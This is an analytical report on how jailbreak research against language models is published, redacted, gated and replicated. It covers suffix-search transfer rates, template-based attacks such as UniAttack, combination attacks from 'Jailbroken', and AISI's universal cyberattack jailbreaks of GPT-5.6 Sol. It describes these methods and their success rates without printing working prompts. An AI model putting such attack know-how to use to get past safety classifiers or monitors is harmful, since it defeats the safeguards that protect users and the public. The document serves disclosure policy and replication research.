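The first two figures are close enough to count as a confirmation, which didn't require the original suffixes. The other two show how easily a faithful implementation can produce a different number. *PAPILLON* attributes the difference to its smaller budget and stricter judge. Liao and Sun ran the search for twice as many steps as Zou and colleagues, so a shorter search can't explain their 20%. Their judges may explain it, and with only 30 requests the standard error is about 7 points.

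For a claim about an average rate, then, the settings and the judge matter more to a replicator than the strings do.

Rerunning a published algorithm is a poor way to check a claim that one particular suffix works on a commercial model. The new search produces a new suffix, and whether that one works is little evidence about the original. Without the original suffixes, even small discrepancies are hard to settle. In their overview of results, Zou and colleagues give a success rate of 53.6% on GPT-4, while their table gives 46.9% for what seems to be the same test. Anyone with the suffixes and the saved answers could recount the successes.

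Liao and Sun faced a larger version of this problem. They ran the search against the four open-weight models that Zou and colleagues had used for one of their suffixes, then tried the result on commercial models.

| Suffix tested | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, March 2023 versions | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Liao and Sun, June 2023 versions | 6% | 0% |

OpenAI may have strengthened its models in the meantime, perhaps because Zou and colleagues had warned the company. Liao and Sun also used stricter judges and different requests, and their search may by chance have found a worse suffix. Testing the original and new suffixes on the same models, with the same judges, would have shown how much of the difference in results came from the suffix.

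### How reliably suffixes transfer

Transfer was uneven from the beginning. The suffix that worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 worked on only 1.8% of requests to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues had found their suffixes partly on Vicuna, whose developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and they suspect this made the suffixes more likely to work on OpenAI's models.

The highest transfer rates also rely on many tries. When Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, the rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% to 86.6%. With 200 suffixes per request, Liao and Sun's generator reached 92% on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 but only 6% on GPT-4. If the tries were independent and every request equally hard, each suffix would need only about a 1.3% chance of working to produce the 92% figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.013)^200 is roughly 0.93. An attack can therefore transfer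 for almost every request even if nearly all of its suffixes fail.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* makes the bolder claim that suffixes from this kind of search inherently transfer, even if the search used only one model and one request. That is hard to reconcile with Liao and Sun's 0% on GPT-4. Both results could hold if a few suffixes transfer very well and most do not. The published rate would then depend on how many candidates the researchers tested before choosing one.

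More recent work suggests that success depends heavily on the target model. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that suffixes transferred only partly between Llama-2 models of different sizes, and got the best results by repeating the procedure for each size. Readable prompts can transfer better than gibberish, and those that *PAPILLON* produced for one small open-weight model worked 70% of the time on another. But the poems, which Bisconti and colleagues hadn't tuned to any model, still ranged from complete failure to complete success, and a model's developer predicted the result better than its size did. FAR.AI's 2026 results for universal jailbreaks differed just as sharply between models.

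The direct measurements of suffix transfer described here mostly concern versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, so they are a poor guide to whether a suffix found today would work on a model with separate safeguard classifiers. Researchers who claim that their suffix works on such a model, but want to keep it private, need to report more than a single percentage. A replicator would want to know how many suffixes they tried, how each one did, how many answers they sampled per request, and which version of the model they tested and when. The poetry paper's list of rates for each withheld poem is a good example.

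## Redacting the description of the method

When a study withholds only its working prompts, readers can still learn from it how to make new ones. Some researchers also cut or blur parts of the description of the method. How much this hinders readers depends on what the researchers cut, and they use words like "redacted" and "sanitised" for cuts that have very different effects.

### Three depths of redaction

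In the shallowest redaction, researchers publish the attack template but replace the harmful request inside it with a placeholder. In a deeper redaction, they also withhold the template and explain in general terms how the attack works, as the industry consortium MLCommons did for its jailbreak benchmark. In the deepest, they report only that an attack exists, how much effort it took to find and what it achieved.

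| What the researchers remove | What an attacker still has | What a replicator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | A finished template that accepts any request | Nearly everything needed for a rerun, provided the request list is available |
| Payload and template | The idea, and often a list of ingredients to assemble | Enough to reimplement the attack, though different wording may change the success rate |
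| The whole description | The knowledge that a search can succeed, and roughly how long it takes | A claim to believe or doubt, and the option of starting a new search |

### Removing only the payload

In *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced UniAttack, a system that merges elements of known attacks into new templates. They tested it on 520 harmful requests per model, sending one message per request. Its success rate averaged 87% across the eight models with safeguards, ranging from 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 99% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

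In their release statement, they promise to balance transparency with preventing misuse. They publish the template library, but call it "desensitized" because they have replaced all the malicious payloads with placeholders.

Redacting the harmful requests but publishing the templates removes almost nothing that an attacker needs. People who want help with a crime already know which crime, and can type their own request in a few seconds. The hard part is finding the wording that gets a model to answer, and the templates contain all of it.

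The same repository also contains the redacted payloads. Its data folder includes a set of harmful requests derived from AdvBench, the public list that Zou and colleagues released in 2023, and a demonstration script runs the attack once the user enters a key for a hosted model. Even if the redaction had been worth making, readers could have found the payloads in the repository.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of what withholding the templates would have achieved. They skipped the stage that writes polished templates and built prompts directly from the extracted attack elements. Average success on the same eight models, calculated from their results, fell from 87% to 54%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 36% to 9%. Withholding the templates would therefore have hindered attackers somewhat, and proportionally most on the best-defended model. However, the repository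 also contains the code that writes templates, so that code would have had to be withheld too. The percentages are only a rough guide, because many are round fractions, which suggests that the test used far fewer than the original 520 requests.

This release is useful to replicators, who get the code, the templates, the exact model versions and the program that scores the answers. Wang and colleagues encrypted the saved answers so that only the paper's reviewers could read them. That restriction is easier to defend, since some of the answers may be harmful in themselves, but it prevents outsiders from rescoring the reported 87% without running everything again. It is also fragile, because the statement puts the password in the paper's appendix and the researchers have to remember to delete it from every public copy.

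Redacting the payload does make sense in a few cases. The request can itself be informative, for example if it quotes an unpublished software vulnerability. Sometimes the request can't be separated from the template, as with the hand-written poems in the poetry study, where removing the request would have removed most of the poem. For an ordinary template with a slot for the request, the main benefit is that readers don't have to see unpleasant text.

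### Removing the template as well

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly to find out why jailbreaks work. It offers two explanations. One is that a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe. The other is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand, so unusual inputs get past it.

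The strongest attacks combined several simple techniques. The best combination got harmful answers to 94% of 32 test requests on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude v1.3. On a larger set of 317 requests, which the researchers hadn't seen until they had collected the data, the figures were 93% and 87%.

Wei and colleagues describe many of the simple techniques in enough detail to copy, sometimes giving the exact wording. For the three combinations, they list the components but omit the assembled prompts. They write in their impact statement that the presentation "centers around the conceptual aspects instead of details of attacks", because they wanted to identify weaknesses in existing safety methods, not to create new jailbreaks. They shared preliminary findings with OpenAI and Anthropic before submitting the paper.

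An attacker who read the paper in 2023 would have known which parts the prompt needed and only had to write them. That would probably have taken hours, though nobody seems to have timed it. Whether it was worth doing depended on the target. A popular template from a website for sharing jailbreaks worked on 86% of the 317 requests to GPT-4, so the withheld prompt would have gained an attacker only 7 percentage points. The same template failed every time on Claude v1.3. The substitute therefore took almost no effort to get for GPT-4, and the redaction could only have slowed down people attacking Claude.

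Replicators got the rules for labelling answers, the sampling settings, the dates of the tests, and an account of where the requests came from. They can't recover the exact wording of the attacks, which affects how often they succeed. When Wei and colleagues changed one short phrase in a simple attack, its success rate on GPT-4 dropped from 22% to 6% of the 32 requests. A replicator could include every listed element and still get a much lower rate than the original.

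The main text lists one more ingredient in the strongest combination than the appendix does. The researchers may have grouped the parts differently in the two places, but readers would need the withheld prompt to check.

EasyJailbreak, an open-source library released in 2024, includes versions of all three combination attacks, so the redaction no longer matters to an attacker. But the library's versions have the same names as the originals and may not have the same wording, so a different success rate wouldn't show that the 2023 figures were wrong.

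*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the explanation about the narrow range of safety training by combining attacks to see whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed together. This test needs only the concept, which Wei and colleagues published in full. The results provide little evidence about whether their best combination really worked on 94% of requests in spring 2023.

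This redaction suited the paper because its main claim was an explanation, which readers could test without the prompts. If the main claim had been the 94% figure, withholding the prompts would have removed the most direct way to check it.

### Reporting only the result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, searched for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released the model in July 2026. The public account is a single paragraph in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI's blog, which listed posts up to 26 October 2026, had none on these jailbreaks.

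According to the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The testers often needed only hours, but unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations, see the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and watch the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported, and AISI expects that more testing would turn up similar ones.

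| Claim | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | That the affected company says so itself | How many there were, and how many kinds of request each one covered |
| They often took only hours | Nothing directly | The number of hours and testers, and how much the special access helped |
| The jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public cyberattack benchmarks | Nothing, without knowing which benchmarks | The benchmarks and the scores |
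| OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks | Nothing, without the inputs to retry | Whether each fix holds |
| AISI expects to find more | Whether anyone later reports one | Whether a later one resembles those AISI found |

It is still fairly believable that the jailbreaks existed, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons not to mention them. The statement about fixes is weaker evidence because OpenAI benefits from it, and the only outside opinion in the paragraph is AISI's expectation that the problem will recur.

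An attacker learns that GPT-5.6 Sol has universal jailbreaks and that cyberattack requests are a promising place to look. That might encourage a search, but it doesn't shorten it much. The public learns that the model was less safe than the leaderboard results alone would have suggested. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, published the same month, listed no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, even in cybersecurity. Both findings can be true, since AISI had privileged access and may also have tested earlier versions of the safeguards.

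The paragraph could have included more detail without helping attackers. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI describes the best universal jailbreak found by its own automated search, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after further fixes. These numbers show how much ability the jailbreak preserved, how often it got through and whether the fix worked, without revealing the attack.

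AISI's test of the previous model also left a more specific public record. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. According to the article, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards. The time taken, the success rate and the fact that the final version was not verified are all safe to publish, and they give later testers results to compare with their own.

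OpenAI does at least tell readers that the card's safeguards section is a public summary of an internal report, and that the full version contains information that could be useful to attackers. Without a notice like that, readers may assume the evidence is weak because the description has little detail.

### Two precedents from biology

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. That December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The plan was to give the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured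 full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

In October 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, from a baby with botulism. They withheld the toxin's gene sequence because no available antitoxin seemed to work against it. By mid-2015, after other laboratories had studied the strain, the sequence was public, and researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. These findings removed the reason for secrecy and undermined much of the original claim to a new type, which outsiders had been unable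 to judge properly without the sequence.

The botulinum redaction lasted longer partly because it was narrower. The researchers withheld one well-defined item for one stated reason, and further research could show whether that reason still applied. The proposed H5N1 redaction covered a large part of two papers and had no obvious end. A jailbreak team can follow the botulinum example, for instance by withholding a template until the developer confirms a fix and saying so in the paper. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can sometimes block a jailbreak in days, while immunizing people takes longer, but that difference is if anything a reason for jailbreak redactions to end sooner.

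### How redactions fail

Many redactions fail because the missing part is somewhere else. These are the places to check before publishing.

- Earlier versions often stay online. Preprint servers usually keep every version of a paper, and code repositories keep deleted files in their history, so removing a template from the latest copy may achieve nothing.
- Figures can show what the text omits. A screenshot of a successful attack may include the whole prompt, and a black box drawn over text in a PDF sometimes leaves the text underneath available to copy.
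- Appendices and supplementary files get less scrutiny than the main text. *PAPILLON*'s prompt-writing instructions are in its appendix, and UniAttack's figures include similar ones. Some preprint servers also offer a paper's source files, which may contain passages that the researchers deleted from view but not from the file.
- Saved model answers may repeat parts of the prompt that produced them.
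- Talks and interviews count as publication too. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, months before the board asked him to redact them.

Sometimes the description left after redaction is enough to rebuild the method without any leak, as it was in the poetry study. The timed rebuild suggested earlier will show this if the colleague or AI agent attempting it gets the redacted paper and everything else the team has made public. In October 2026, AISI published a similar test of whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If the rebuild succeeds quickly, the redaction mostly hinders people trying to replicate the results.

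A description can also reveal too little for reviewers to judge the claim. "We found a universal jailbreak in a leading model" could mean that one prompt worked on three mild requests, or that it unlocked hours of expert help with a cyberattack. Reviewers need to know the judge, the number of tries, the model's settings, what access the researchers had and which kinds of request they tried. If a paper omits these details as well as the method, reviewers can't tell a dangerous discovery from a scoring mistake, and should ask for the details before accepting the claim.

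## Giving code and prompts only on request

Researchers who withhold or redact material keep it from both replicators and attackers. With gated access, people have to apply for the material, so the researchers can approve replicators and turn attackers away. This works only if the researchers can tell the two apart and somebody answers the applications.

In the earlier example, withholding a template delayed an attacker by one hour and a replicator by eight. Suppose the researchers instead give the template to approved applicants, and an honest application takes half an hour. The replicator loses half an hour plus the wait for an answer. The attacker still loses an hour, unless getting approved dishonestly takes less time.

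The gate adds a term to the formula for both sides: G, the effort of getting through it. The attacker's added effort is then min(R, S, G) − U, and the replicator's is min(R, G) − U. A good gate makes G small for replicators and large for attackers. The artifact is practically public if anyone can get it with one click, and practically withheld if nobody answers applications.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

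Researchers usually decide for themselves who gets access, and some say very little about how they decide. *ADVERSA* offers summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers" but doesn't explain who qualifies or how they are verified. Without those details, applicants don't know whether a request is worth making, and peer reviewers can't judge whether the check would stop anyone.

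*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents, has a much more specific policy. Applicants for the add-on files name their institution, write from an academic or industry security address that the researchers can verify, and briefly describe what they want the files for. They also promise not to pass the files on, and acknowledge how far the problem has been fixed. The researchers review each request and send approved applicants a link that expires. The labels for the add-ons are public, so only people who need the files themselves have to apply.

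Researchers know their own material best, but they have a conflict of interest when they decide who gets access to it, because the applicant they least want to help may be the one most likely to find a mistake. They can avoid this by letting a third party handle requests. The benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) contains data from hospital records, so its creators distribute it through PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. Applicants must complete a recognised course on research with human subjects and sign a data-use agreement with PhysioNet, so the benchmark's creators don't have to judge anyone's motives.

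Jailbreak research doesn't seem to have a gatekeeper like PhysioNet, although *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes controlled access for authorised auditors.

None of the usual evidence shows what an applicant intends to do. A university email address proves only that somebody has a university account. Every undergraduate has one, and a criminal may be able to buy a stolen one. A stated purpose is easy to invent. A training course takes longer and leaves a record under the applicant's name, so it probably deters more of the casual attackers. A well-funded criminal group could still meet all of these requirements, so these checks are most useful for artifacts that would mainly help people with little skill or patience, such as templates.

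### Terms, records and the end of access

The terms usually limit recipients to research and forbid them to share the files. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), which deals with datasets about people, warns that creators can't enforce such limits once others have the data. It recommends reviewing requests for sensitive data case by case. Terms are still worth writing, since honest recipients will follow them and may not otherwise realise that they shouldn't forward a file to a colleague. If the recipient's institution signs the agreement, the researchers can also complain to it about violations.

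A record of who received which version, and when, lets researchers warn recipients if an old prompt turns out to work on a new model. It can also help them trace a leak, but only if the copies differ. One easy way to do this is to order the entries differently for each recipient. That wouldn't change most results, but a careful leaker could shuffle the entries.

Replicators also need a way to check that the files they receive are the ones behind the published results. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting open-weight models against the removal of their safety training, comes with public lists of its data files and their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If researchers publish the hashes of gated files with the paper, they can't replace a file unnoticed later.

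Ending a recipient's access, for example by letting a download link expire, stops further downloads but doesn't remove copies already on their computer. The researchers have to trust the recipient to delete those.

The researchers may also become unreachable. Savage and Vickers asked ten medical researchers for their data for *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* (2009), and two of the email addresses no longer worked. The problem may be worse for jailbreak papers by students, who often lose their university addresses when they graduate. A shared mailbox, a repository with several administrators and a named successor all help. The policy can also set a date when the request requirement ends and state whether the files will then be made public or deleted.

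### Automatic and manual approval on Hugging Face

Many researchers use Hugging Face to handle access requests. Its *Gated datasets* explains that the site accepts requests automatically unless the owner chooses otherwise. Users agree to share their contact details, accept the owner's terms and get the files. The owner can add questions and checkboxes, for instance about the user's employer or intended use, but with automatic approval nobody reads the answers before the download starts.

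With manual review, each request waits until the owner accepts or rejects it. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes how an organisation can do this with one gate for many datasets and models. Administrators see lists of pending, accepted and rejected users, and can revoke access at any time, whether approval is manual or automatic. A rejected user can't ask again. An approved user gets everything in the collection, including whatever the organisation adds later. If a team adds dangerous prompts to a collection of harmless test sets, everyone it has already approved will get those prompts too.

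"Gated on Hugging Face" can thus mean that a person reviewed every applicant or that approval was automatic. Automatic approval still produces a list of recipients, shows them the terms, and probably keeps the files away from programs that copy public web pages in bulk. But an attacker with a throwaway email address gets through in a minute or two, so researchers should state in the paper which mode they use.

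### Three policies compared

Three recent gates differ in what they protect as well as in how strict they are.

Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, collected 1,554 plain requests for malicious code to test whether models refuse them. They plan to release the requests as a gated Hugging Face dataset for "bona fide researchers" and to make their code and labels public. The requests are payloads without jailbreaks, and all of them come from four benchmarks that were already public, so the gate barely hinders an attacker.

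Two of the policy's more unusual provisions protect the people who wrote the requests. The maintainers of the four source benchmarks get 14 days to review the release before anyone has access. Afterwards, any of the original authors can ask Young and Moody to remove their text. Young and Moody promise to acknowledge the request within five business days and remove the text within 30 days, keeping only the labels and identifiers.

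Removals could make later replications harder. Two source benchmarks that had no explicit licence supplied 793 of the requests, or 51%. If both teams asked for removal, new applicants would get only about half of the original test set. They could recover the missing requests only if the source benchmarks were still available.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) have more reason to restrict access to their work in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*. It includes OptJail, a program that automatically produces jailbreak prompts for image generators, and 200 prompts it generated. After the paper is accepted and a 90-day wait for the affected companies has passed, they plan to share both with people who have an institutional affiliation and sign a research-use agreement. They argue that keeping attacks private delays rediscovery but doesn't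 prevent it.

The paper's reviewers can see everything, including the generated images. Later recipients won't get the images, but they should be able to recreate them from the prompts and random seeds. Withholding the images therefore keeps them from the public but hardly restricts approved recipients.

SORRY-Bench (2025) is a collection of about 9,200 unsafe requests, most of them misspelled, translated or otherwise altered versions of 440 originals. Its licence takes effect when somebody clicks to accept it or accesses the data. It permits commercial research but forbids recipients from sharing the data. The maintainers may end the agreement at any time without needing a reason, and recipients must then destroy their copies.

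| | Young and Moody | Chen and colleagues | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the gate | 1,554 requests for malicious code | Attack program and jailbreak prompts | About 9,200 unsafe requests |
| Stated condition for entry | Being a "bona fide" researcher in a defensive field | Institutional affiliation and a signed agreement | Accepting the licence |
| Forbidden uses | Attacks, evading filters, and training models to write more malicious code | Anything outside the research-use agreement | Illegal content, harmful training, any transfer |
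| Removal or deletion | Text removed from the dataset within 30 days if an original author asks | No procedure given | Recipients delete their copies on demand and confirm it in writing |

Chen and colleagues set the strictest conditions of the three, and their artifacts are also the most useful to an attacker. But Chen and colleagues don't specify who will review the applications or which institutions qualify.

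SORRY-Bench's terms give its maintainers the most control after release. If a replicator published an unwelcome finding, the maintainers could, without giving a reason, take back the data needed to defend it. A fairer clause would let recipients keep one copy to check results they had already published.

Requiring approval for access doesn't have to slow people down after they are approved. PyRIT, a tool for automated safety testing, can load SORRY-Bench with the user's own Hugging Face access token, so approved users can include the data in routine tests.

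### How often researchers honour requests

Since February 2011, the journal *Science* has required authors to provide data and code on request. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, tested how well this worked on a random sample of 204 papers. They obtained data or code for 44% and reproduced the findings of 26%.

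The 44% overstates how well asking worked, because it includes papers whose materials were already online. *Replicability or reproducibility?* reports that there were 24 of these, and that Stodden and colleagues wrote to authors about the other 180. They obtained materials for 36%, which fits the 44% if the 36% refers to those 180 papers (24 + 0.36 × 180 is about 89, or 44% of 204). About a quarter of the authors never replied. Others asked for reasons, made promises they didn't keep, or pointed to supplementary files that the researchers had already seen.

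Researchers may be even less likely to keep a promise to share data when no journal rule backs it. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, asked medical and biological researchers for data they had promised in their papers to share. The papers appeared in 333 open-access journals in January 2019. Of 1,792 authors, 254 (14%) replied and 123 (7%) sent the data, according to the abstract quoted in metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?* Nearly half of those who replied shared their data, so failure to reply was a much bigger obstacle than refusal.

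Smaller tests had similar results. Of Savage and Vickers's ten requests, two went to dead addresses, three got no answer, and four were refused, even after a reminder of the journal's rules. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* covers five trials whose authors offered data on request, but the researchers couldn't reach any of them.

Nobody seems to have run a test like this on jailbreak papers, or on other machine-learning or security papers. *Replicability or reproducibility?* cites the nearest figure, from an older survey in which only 6% of 400 algorithms from two leading AI conferences came with code. The survey covered only what researchers published unprompted, so it doesn't show how many would have shared their code on request.

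The rates for jailbreak papers could be higher or lower than those in medicine. A jailbreak team doesn't need patients' consent and probably keeps its prompts in one file, but it can also more easily justify refusing a request. A research group could easily measure the rate by sending the same email to the teams behind 100 papers that promise artifacts on request and counting the answers.

The time a gate takes from replicators depends heavily on the response rate. Suppose a replicator spends half an hour applying for the template, and eight hours rebuilding it if the application fails. At the 36% rate from *Science*, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.64 × 8, or about 5.6 hours. At Gabelica and colleagues' 7%, it is about 7.9 hours, almost the same as the eight hours needed if the researchers had withheld the template.

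Researchers who share code and prompts only on request can give outsiders some reason to trust the process by publishing how many requests they received, how many they approved and how long people waited. Peer reviewers can ask for a named contact and a deadline for replies.

### Leaks

In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted the models' parameters as a torrent, a file that users download from one another, so anyone could get them without applying. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but it had no way to recall the copies.

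Withdrawing the original doesn't help much either. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that people kept downloading MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, as a torrent after its creators took it down, and that datasets other researchers had derived from it also stayed online. Jailbreak prompts are much easier to leak than these datasets, since a whole collection may fit in an email and a recipient can accidentally publish it along with some code.

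The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients would be 1 − 0.99^n.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 87% |

To keep the risk of a leak among 200 recipients down to 10%, the researchers would need to choose people of whom only about 1 in 1,900 would leak. SORRY-Bench's page showed 1,129 downloads in a month. Many of these were probably repeat downloads, but if 200 different people made them and each had the assumed 1% chance of leaking, the risk would be the 87% shown in the table.

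Real leaks aren't fully independent. If the same careless habit causes several of them, the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives. But a recipient is often a whole research group. If 50 approved applicants each share the files with four colleagues who are just as likely to leak them, 250 people have the files, and the chance of a leak rises to 92%.

Giving material to many people on request therefore mostly delays a leak. That delay may be enough for a working prompt if the developer blocks it before it leaks, but not for harmful outputs, which remain useful even after the model is fixed. One or two competent groups can confirm a result, so researchers could start by approving about five applicants while the jailbreak still works, then approve more after the fix.

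### Who gets left out

Requiring an institutional affiliation for access puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. This is a serious objection in jailbreak research, where hobbyists find some of the attacks and may be as able as a university group to check them. The requirement also affects which results get checked, because an established team can end up deciding which of its critics see the evidence.

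Several complaints on Hugging Face show how this can happen, although they don't show how common it is. In *Reapply for database/model access after rejection*, a user attributes a refusal to their university email address not being the main one on their account. After linking the address, the user got access to another model from the same administrator but couldn't reapply for the first.

Meta's gated image model SAM 3 has drawn similar complaints. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720 applied as an independent researcher and was refused. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart gave the Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation and was also refused, so a university affiliation isn't always enough to get access. Neither applicant seems to have known why.

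Sometimes the people who review access requests can't explain a refusal even if they want to. In the forum post *Gated Models*, someone from a Stanford laboratory that hosts gated medical models complains that Hugging Face's website has no field for a rejection message. The laboratory could submit a reason through the site's API, but applicants didn't see it.

Despite the fairness objection, sharing material with some people is better than withholding it from everyone when it is too dangerous to publish. But that doesn't justify restricting access to material that would otherwise have been public. Young and Moody's requests seem to be such a case, since anyone can already get them from the four sources.

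Instead of requiring a university job, researchers could accept a training course, a record of earlier vulnerability reports, or a reference from somebody who knows the applicant's work. These take longer to check than a university email address, and a newcomer may have none of them. But an email address is weak evidence of good intentions, so relying on it excludes many honest people for little gain in safety. Researchers should also give refused applicants a reason and a chance to correct any mistake.

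Researchers can reduce the unfairness further by restricting less of their material. The team that distributes its medical benchmark through PhysioNet publishes its code, the models' answers and their scores openly, because none of these contain patients' data. Jailbreak researchers may have to restrict the answers, but they rarely have to restrict the scores. *Fool's Gold* includes public verdicts, counts and scores from which anyone can recalculate the reported statistics without seeing the harmful text. Its full scoring instructions and worked examples are available only to "vetted researchers", and according to its artifact policy, the public code alone can't reproduce the exact training runs. People without access can check the arithmetic, but not whether the judge was right to count an answer as harmful.

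## Demonstrating the attack on retired, patched or older models

Researchers may not need to restrict access to an attack if they demonstrate it only on a model that is retired, patched, or too old to be of much use to attackers. This protects people only if the attack also fails on models currently in use, and researchers can't tell whether it does from the target's age.

### Four kinds of target

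| Target | Whom an attacker can still harm | Who can rerun the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Retired hosted model | Nobody through that model, but possibly people through a successor with the same weakness | Usually only the developer |
| Hosted model patched against the attack | People within reach of any variant that the fix misses | Anyone can resend the prompt, but its failure doesn't show that it ever worked |
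| Older open-weight model | Anyone that model is capable enough to help harm, for as long as copies exist | Anyone with suitable hardware, indefinitely |
| Current model | Anyone the most capable models could help harm, until the developer responds | Anyone with an account, until the developer changes the safeguards or retires the model |

An attack on a retired hosted model is safe to discuss, but outsiders can't repeat the test. If the model is an older open-weight one, they can repeat it indefinitely, but attackers can also keep using the model.

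A provider can retire a hosted model while a paper that attacks it is still in peer review. In 2025 Bisconti and colleagues tested their jailbreak poems on models including Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and requests to a retired model fail. Sonnet 4.5 follows on 30 November, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 nano on 11 December. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most of its models.

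Retiring a model doesn't always end access to it. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is keeping the model available to paying subscribers, and to others on request, after retiring it in January 2026. According to *Partner model deprecations*, Google Cloud gives existing customers four more months with Claude 3 Haiku than Anthropic's own service did. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date. Replicators can try these routes, and researchers who plan to publish on a model's retirement date should first check whether any of them will remain open.

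A prompt that no longer works on a patched model may be safer to publish, but replicators can't use it to check the result, even though the service still exists. They would get a refusal whether the attack once worked or the researchers made it up. Only evidence from before the fix, such as dated logs or the developer's own confirmation, can support the original claim.

For an old open-weight model, one more published jailbreak adds little to what attackers can already do. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker who controls such a model can interfere directly with how it produces answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The larger risk is that the same attack also works on a newer, more capable model.

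### What old targets revealed about newer ones

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran all of them against ten models, using the same source of requests and the same GPT-4o judge. Their text gives averages for five of the models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later update.

| Model | Average success of the 30 attacks | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | Shutdown set for 23 October 2026 |
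| GPT-4o | 74.5% | One version until 23 October 2026, two until 14 January 2027 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | Open-weight |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | Until 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | Open-weight |

The other five were GPT-4, two Claude models that Anthropic has since retired, and two open-weight Llama models. After 1 April 2027, none of the six hosted models will be available on its developer's standard service, so replicators will be able to rerun the experiment only on the four open-weight models.

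On average, newer models appear harder to break, but the averages probably exaggerate the improvement. Nearly all the published results that Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce were on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An attack that failed on those models would have been less likely to be published, so the collection over-represents attacks that work on them.

The average success rate also matters less to an attacker than the best attack available. On GPT-5.1, six of the 30 attacks never worked, while the three most successful ones that Fang and colleagues name worked on 94%, 90% and 78% of requests. Results on an older model wouldn't have shown which attacks would still work on GPT-5.1. In the earlier tests on GPT-4o, the rebuilt versions of TAP and JAIL-CON-CIT had similar success rates (86% and 90.6%), although the request lists and judges differed. On GPT-5.1, their success rates were 0% and 94%.

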